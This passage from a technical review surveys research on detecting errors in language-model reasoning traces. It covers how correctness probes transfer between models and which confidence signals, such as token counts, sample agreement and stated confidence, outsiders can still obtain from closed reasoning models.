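The transferred mathematics probe performs close to chance on gpt-oss-20b, although a probe trained on that model works about as well as the others. The hidden states therefore contain the information, but in a form the transferred probe can't use. This is the closest thing to a test on a thinking model, since gpt-oss-20b ran at medium effort and learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning.

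The cause is unclear. gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and Bakker and Louizos suggest this may contribute. But the trivia probes transferred to the same model very well, so architecture alone can't explain the failure. gpt-oss-20b may also still be generating its reasoning after 128 tokens, when an instruction-tuned model is already writing its solution, so averages over those tokens may describe different kinds of text.

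### Weak models, updates and prompts

Probes transfer better from smaller models to larger ones than the reverse. On two-option MMLU questions, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the 70B model itself. The same probe had an AUROC of only 0.682 on the 1B model it was trained on. A probe trained on the 70B model was at chance on the 1B model, with an AUROC of 0.505.

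Probes generally transfer poorly to models that often answer incorrectly. On two-option TruthfulQA questions, Llama-3.2-3B was right 55.8% of the time, and probes from the other five models had an average AUROC of 0.464 on it, though its own probe still worked well. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and how well other models' probes worked on it was 0.976.

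One explanation is that the transferred probes partly detect which option the model favors. That option is usually the right one for a strong model, but not for a model that is close to guessing. Probes for the model's own choice transferred almost perfectly, with calibrated AUROCs of 0.983 to 0.999, which supports this explanation. If so, good transfer on trivia is weaker evidence of a shared representation of *correctness* than it seems.

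Probes can also become outdated when a developer updates a model. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to recognize unsafe prompts in two Qwen2.5 models, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples that included refusals. The AUROC of ordinary probes fell by 0.048 to 0.098, while that of anchored probes combining six layers fell by 0.001 to 0.042. Anchored probes using a single layer did worse than ordinary probes on the 7B model, so combining layers may matter more here than the anchors do. Lowering the models' numerical precision had little effect on the six-layer probes.

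Shortening the prompt for trivia questions lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by 0.111 and of same-model anchored probes by 0.081. The AUROC of calibrated transferred probes changed by only about 0.011. The researchers suggest that same-model probes rely partly on features tied to one model and one prompt, which a transferred probe can't use. Transferred probes also kept some predictive value when both the model and the dataset changed, with an AUROC of 0.705 from MATH to GSM8K.

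### Rotating one model onto another

Instead of describing both models by angles, a researcher can convert one model's hidden states into the other's directions. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, do this with a rotation. They run 600 neutral sentences through both models and record one hidden state per sentence, at 60% of each model's depth. After subtracting the averages, they have paired vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$, and they look for the rotation $R$ that brings them closest together:

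$$\min_R \sum_i \lVert R\,a_i - b_i\rVert^2$$

A probe with weights $w$ on the first model becomes a probe with weights $Rw$ on the second, where $R$ is a rotation matrix. If the models' widths differ, $R$ is instead a rectangular matrix that preserves lengths and angles as far as possible.

Across 30 pairs of models, the rotated probes had AUROCs 0.11 to 0.19 higher than the all-layer anchored probes, depending on the type of probe. This comparison may understate how well anchors can work, because Alpman and Altun seem to have used neutral sentences as anchors for both methods, while Bakker and Louizos take theirs from the task's training data.

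More flexible conversions matched the 600 sentences more closely but transferred probes less well. These conversions shrink some directions much more than others, which can distort the direction a probe depends on. The simplest probe, the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes, was also the most reliable.

What the label describes matters more for reasoning traces. On labels that depend only on the prompt, such as whether a request is safe, these simple probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance performance. The study's MATH-500 test is one of these cases, because its label is a property of the problem and the researchers recorded the hidden states before the models wrote anything. Its AUROC of 0.78 after transfer, compared with 0.79 without, therefore doesn't show that probes for the correctness of a reasoning trace transfer.

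Probes transferred less well when their labels depended on the model's own behavior. For probes that predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 with logistic probes and from 0.78 to 0.71 with the simpler ones. One reason is that the models behaved differently on the same prompts. Their labels had an agreement score of only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Whether a trace is correct also depends on the model, so correctness probes could similarly lose accuracy when two models fail on different problems.

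Alpman and Altun also calculated how many labels a transferred probe saves. On their MATH-500 task, the transferred probe did as well as a new probe trained on 57 labeled examples. On a prompt-safety task, it matched a new probe trained on at most 4. They recommend retraining whenever the original labeled texts are available. Retraining will often be the better choice for mathematics traces, because software can check new answers against a key. Transfer is more useful where checking is expensive or the original data are private.

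In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) train a small network to convert one model's activations into another's. It builds each layer of one model from a weighted mixture of the other model's layers, with weights that depend on the prompt. Across 42 ordered pairs of models, a layer in one model generally corresponded to a band of neighboring layers in the other rather than a single layer. A hallucination detector moved with this network worked better than one moved with conversions that fixed the matching of layers in advance. The network must be trained for every pair of models, but training needs only about 1,000 unlabeled conversations.

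### Step position in three versions of Llama

Models that share their starting weights may not need conversion. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the base, instruction-tuned and DeepSeek-R1-distilled versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt asked for numbered steps. For each step, a probe on the hidden state just before a step marker predicted whether that step came next.

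The researchers applied each version's probes directly to the other two. Accuracy at the best layer for each case was above 0.90 for nearly all combinations. Averaged over all layers, it ranged from 0.77 to 1.00, with 17 of 36 averages above 0.90. High accuracy is easier to reach for the later steps, because a probe that always answered "not step 5" would usually be right. But probes trained on shuffled labels reached only 0.59, so the three versions share information about how far the solution has progressed.

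The models may not share information about correctness. Sun and colleagues trained a correctness probe only on the instruction-tuned model. The probe had an AUROC of 0.85 from the last steps of a GSM8K solution, compared with 0.65 for the number of steps alone. Its AUROC from the first steps was about 0.63. They never applied this probe to the base or distilled model, though they could have done so with the same files and procedure.

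Their other results suggest that correctness might transfer less well than step position. On new datasets, the step probes kept best-layer accuracies of at least 0.85, but the correctness probe's AUROC fell to 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU.

### Removing a shared direction

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested correctness probes across models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. A probe trained to predict one model's successes was 66% accurate at predicting another model's successes, compared with 55% with shuffled labels and 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome.

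That is a gain of only about 3 points over the simplest guess. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so it can't have detected an error in a trace. It may only have learned which problems are hard for most models. Usama and Chang don't explain how they applied a probe to a model with hidden states of a different width, which makes the result harder to interpret.

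They then tested whether models use this information when they answer. If a unit vector $w$ marks the direction that predicts correctness, the following formula removes it from a hidden state:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot w)\,w$$

For example, removing the direction (0, 1) from (3, 4) leaves (3, 0). Usama and Chang removed a small set of such directions, and only 1.5% of the answers changed. Very few problems qualified for this test, because only five of the 800 were solved by all 14 models in the main group. On a larger set of problems, each solved by at least 10 of the 14 models, 5.5% of answers changed, ranging from 3% to 7% across eight models.

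Usama and Chang conclude that the models share information about correctness without making much use of it. But the models could hold the same information in other directions, or in a form that a linear probe can't find. The result is also unsurprising if the direction mainly represents difficulty, since knowing that a problem is hard doesn't reveal its answer. The result isn't a serious problem for someone who only wants to rank traces, because a signal can predict errors without causing them.

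### A test across training regimes and thinking modes

As of early December 2026, no study seems to have tested whether a correctness probe transfers between thinking modes, or between models that differ mainly in their reasoning training. Such a test would be fairly easy to set up with open-weight models:

| Train the probe on | Apply it to | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Thinking mode |
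| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL-1.5B | Further reinforcement learning |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation instead of instruction tuning |

The two models in each pair have the same width and depth and share their starting weights, so a researcher could apply the probe both directly and through anchors. If only the anchored version worked, training probably moved the information to different directions. If both versions failed but a probe trained on the second model worked, the two models would represent correctness differently, as seems to happen with gpt-oss-20b.

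Each model should write many traces per problem, so that the researcher can report AUROC within problems as well as pooled. Comparing finished traces at 10%, 50% and 100% of their length would be fairer than comparing them at fixed positions such as token 128, because Qwen3-8B writes almost three times as many tokens on AIME with thinking on as with it off. The problems should include both mathematics and knowledge questions, since Furuya and Tanimura found that turning thinking on raised average StALT on one kind and lowered it on the other.

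The baselines should include trace length, a question-only predictor and a probe trained on the second model. The researcher should also apply the first model's cutoff unchanged and count the incorrect traces it accepts. If the pooled AUROC stayed high but the within-problem AUROC fell to 0.5, the probe would only be separating hard problems from easy ones on the second model.

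## Reasoning systems whose internals outsiders cannot read

The strongest reasoning models are closed. Customers send questions to the developer's servers through an API (a programming interface) and see only what the developer chooses to return. Most of the signals described so far require token probabilities or hidden states, so outsiders have to rely on whatever the developer returns with the answer.

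### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return

OpenAI does not return the raw traces of its reasoning models. Developers can request a summary, and each response includes the exact number of reasoning tokens. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request token probabilities or set the temperature only if they turn reasoning off by setting the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but the stronger GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reject it.

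No setting returns Claude's raw trace, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*. On newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, the trace field is empty unless the developer requests a summary, which a different model writes. Customers pay for the whole trace, so the output token count covers both the trace and the visible answer. The guide describes no way to get token probabilities. Developers can't rely on asking Claude to write out its reasoning in the answer, because newer models may refuse.

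Google also returns only summaries of the reasoning in its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models, along with a separate count of thinking tokens. In 2025 it began offering token probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, as described in its *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. Newer models seem not to return them. In the forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer called J_Kvt reports getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer quotes an error message for two Gemini 3 previews: "Logprobs is not supported for this model". Neither thread covers Gemini 4.

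| | OpenAI's GPT-6 models | Newer Claude models | Gemini 3 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Summary on request | Summary on request | Summary on request |
| Token probabilities | Only with reasoning off | No documented option | Developers report errors |
| Token count | Reasoning tokens | All output tokens, including reasoning | Reasoning tokens |

All three companies also return an encrypted form of the reasoning. Developers can't read it, but they can send it back so that the model continues from where it stopped. OpenAI discards these encrypted items when a developer switches to another model family, partly as a safeguard against distillation.

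### Which signals an outsider can still compute

| Signal | What it needs | Possible on a closed reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty, DeepConf, TokenProbe | Token probabilities along the trace | No |
| Latent-Trajectory signals, deep-thinking ratio, StALT, probes | Hidden states | No |
| Counts of words such as "maybe" | Full text of the trace | No |
| Trace length | Token count | Yes, approximately for Claude |
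| Agreement among samples | Several answers | Yes |
| Stated confidence | A request in the prompt | Yes |

A summary can't replace the trace for these calculations. An outsider could run an open model over a Claude summary and compute token confidence, but the result would measure how predictable the summarizer's prose is. Counting words like "wait" and "maybe" is also unreliable, since a summary may leave them all out.

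When OpenAI returns token probabilities, they cover an answer given without reasoning. A developer could still use them for one of the earlier methods, asking GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning off and turning it on only if confidence is low, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues did with open models. Their margin measure needs only two candidates per token. It worked on gpt-oss-20b but not on Qwen3, so the developer would have to test it on Terra first.

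DeepConf's formula needs the probabilities of 20 candidate tokens, but earlier OpenAI models haven't always provided even two. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer reported getting the chosen token's probability from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 but a server error when requesting two or more alternatives.

For someone choosing among several samples, the missing probabilities usually matter little. An outsider can take a majority vote on any closed model, and on open models confidence scores improved on that vote only slightly on average. The probabilities matter more for tasks where answers rarely match exactly, such as writing code, and for stopping weak traces early.

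### Agreement, length and stated confidence

Agreement is the share of samples that give the same answer. If 12 of 16 samples end in 204, the agreement is 0.75. Agreement can indicate which questions a model is likely to get wrong, but it can't distinguish between traces that end in the same answer.

Reinforcement learning may also make agreement between samples a weaker sign of correctness. Samples agreed more often after reinforcement learning in the models Wu and colleagues tested, and Althoubi found that samples often agree even when they are wrong. If closed models have had more reinforcement learning than the open ones, their samples could agree even more, whether or not the answers are right.

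Outsiders have little control over how varied the samples are. They can't change the temperature on newer Claude models, or set it on OpenAI's models while those are reasoning. Results from an open model sampled at a temperature of 0.6 may not apply to these models, because outsiders can't reproduce that setting.

Token counts are the easiest substitute to collect, and trace length has been a fairly good signal on open models. It should also work on closed ones, since OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens for simpler tasks and Google says Gemini adjusts its reasoning to the complexity of the request. But length may then mostly reflect the difficulty of the question rather than the quality of the attempt.

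The counts have some pitfalls:

- Reasoning effort changes the length, so comparisons make sense only between responses at the same setting.
- Claude's count includes the visible answer and any notes written between tool calls. A long answer can therefore look like long reasoning.
- OpenAI's pro mode adds up all the work behind an answer, so its count may not be the length of a single trace.
- Responses that reach the token limit need separate analysis. OpenAI marks them as incomplete.

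A model can be asked to state its confidence with one extra line in the prompt. In the open reasoning models that Devic and colleagues tested, stated confidence predicted correctness across questions about as well as the length of the reasoning trace did, and the sum of the two predicted it slightly better. Outsiders can compute this sum for a closed model. However, reinforcement learning made stated confidence a weaker predictor of correctness in one smaller model.

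Closed models provide some indirect evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change labels many of the findings in its reports as low, medium, high or very high confidence. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) asked models to guess the hidden labels of 300 statements from these reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 48.7% correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing and 36.2% for people without expertise in climate science.

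The models tended to guess too high. On a scale from 0 (low) to 3 (very high), Gemini 2.5 Pro overestimated the label by 0.07 on average, and OpenAI's o3 by 0.17. Larger thinking budgets made Gemini 2.5 Flash more overconfident. This is a weak reason to be wary of confidence stated after long reasoning, because Lacombe and colleagues measured whether models know how certain scientists are about a claim, not whether models know their own answers are right.

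### An open model as reader

Outsiders can also use an open model to assess a closed model's output. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) proposed this when GPT-4 returned no token probabilities. It used the probabilities of an open Llama model to estimate how likely GPT-4's answers were to be right. On 9 of 12 question-answering datasets, this worked better than asking GPT-4 to state its confidence. This may simply be because the same questions are hard for both models.

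Two studies from 2026 tested what a model gets from reading a reasoning trace. In the first, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, used three Qwen3 models and both gpt-oss models on multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes a full trace.
2. The researchers cut it after 10%, 20% and so on, up to 100% of its tokens.
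3. They insert each partial trace into a new prompt, close the reasoning block and have the model generate one token.
4. They record the probability of each answer letter at that token.

Accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from between 31% and 42% with no trace to between 49% and 73% with the full one. To check that the content of the trace was responsible, the researchers replaced it with other text of the same length. The table gives the range over all models and both benchmarks:

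| Inserted text | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace for the question | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The model's own trace with its tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |

The answer probabilities therefore depend mostly on the trace's discussion of the question. They are much less useful for telling whether the trace is correct, because the models became more confident in both right and wrong answers as they read more of it. The confidence gap between the two stayed about the same on GPQA Diamond and shrank for most models on MMLU-Pro.

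Formatting can distort the probabilities too. About 27% of Qwen3-8B's traces contained a command for putting the answer in a box, which pushed the model towards answering "A". Its accuracy dropped sharply over the last 10% of the trace, although the reasoning had hardly changed.

Ballon and colleagues also took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to a second, usually stronger model. They measured how often the second model answered correctly (the rescue rate) and how often it repeated the same wrong answer (the anchoring rate). If the second model gets 40 of 100 such questions right, repeats the wrong answer on 45 and gives a different wrong answer on 15, the rescue rate is 0.40 and the anchoring rate is 0.45. Stronger models often recovered when they could continue reasoning, but often repeated the wrong answer when they had to answer immediately.

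An outsider studying a closed model usually has a weaker open model read the stronger model's work. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with open models as both writers and readers. Three stronger models wrote traces, and four weaker ones, including Qwen3-0.6B and SmolLM3-3B, read ten progressively longer portions of each. The readers either had to answer at once or could continue reasoning first. The tasks were AIME problems, MMLU-Pro questions and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answers are tables with several entries.

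Given the full trace, the reader models scored almost as well as the models that wrote it. The average gap was 0.17 points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic, although Qwen3-0.6B solved only 16% of the AIME problems on its own. How the readers reached their answers depended on the task, and on AIME they mostly copied them from the trace. When they had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers on AIME came only after the right number had appeared in the trace. The true share of copied answers may be slightly lower, because the software counted any appearance of the number, even as an intermediate result.

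On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of the readers' first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer. The readers already differed in accuracy without a trace, and their ranking changed little until near the end of the trace. A reader's answer on this benchmark therefore partly reflects its prior knowledge.

Readers that could continue reasoning made better use of unfinished traces. On AIME, 88% of their first correct answers came before the right number appeared in the trace. On ZebraLogic, they had seen an average of 38% of the correct entries when they first solved a puzzle, compared with 83% when they had to answer at once.

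Cheng and colleagues also propose stopping a trace once several readers agree on an answer. This can save tokens and needs no answer key, and it works better if the agreement lasts over several portions. But agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. The figures on when readers first succeeded cover only traces that ended correctly. Since the readers' accuracy with full traces was close to the writers', the readers probably also copied wrong answers. On AIME, agreement may show only that the trace already contains an answer.

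One way to separate the trace from the reader is to compare the reader's probabilities with and without the trace. For question $x$, partial trace $r$ and answer $y$, the change is

$$\Delta(y) = p(y \mid x, r) - p(y \mid x)$$

Suppose an open model gives answer B a probability of 0.60 before reading a reasoning trace and 0.80 afterwards, so the trace adds 0.20. If a trace for a different question also raises B to 0.65, the content of the original trace accounts for only about 0.15 of the increase. This corrects for the open model's prior knowledge, but a persuasive wrong trace would still produce a large change.

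Neither experiment is possible in this form on current closed models. Outsiders have no raw trace to cut, and newer Claude models reject prompts that contain the start of their reply, so they can't serve as forced readers either. Outsiders could give an open model a growing summary instead, since Google and Anthropic can stream summaries while their models reason, but a summary might omit a mistake or present a tentative answer as settled.

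### Do findings from open models apply?

Findings from open models may also apply to closed ones because the two are built in similar ways. Both generate text token by token, and developers of both use reinforcement learning to teach long reasoning. gpt-oss is probably the closest open relative of the GPT-6 models, because OpenAI trained both. If a pattern appears in Qwen3, DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss despite their different training, it is reasonable to expect it in a closed model too.

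Few internal signals meet that standard, often because they work poorly on gpt-oss. StALT, the logit gap and the transferred mathematics probe were all weak on gpt-oss-20b. The deep-thinking ratio did better, but the evidence is limited. Trace length generally worked on all three groups of models, so the best-supported expectation is that it will also work on a closed model, where outsiders can already measure it.

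These findings may not hold for larger models, because most of the studies used models with fewer than 35 billion parameters, and stronger models make fewer and possibly different mistakes. A signal that detects when a small model repeats itself or runs out of tokens may be of little use in a model that rarely does either.

The companies also disclose little about how they train their models. This matters because confidence signals changed direction even between open models with published training methods. Without training details, an outsider can't tell which open model a closed one resembles.

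A more capable model may also do more of its reasoning inside the network and write less of it down. Its trace could then be short even on a hard question, which would make length a weaker signal and leave less for another model to read. Hidden states might still contain useful information, but only the developer could check. Developers can run every test in this field, including trained probes, on their own models.

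Outsiders do better to measure the available signals directly than to extrapolate from other models. They could choose 100 questions that the closed model gets right about half the time, collect 20 responses to each at one effort setting, and compute the within-problem AUROC of token count and stated confidence. They would have to repeat the test for each new version.
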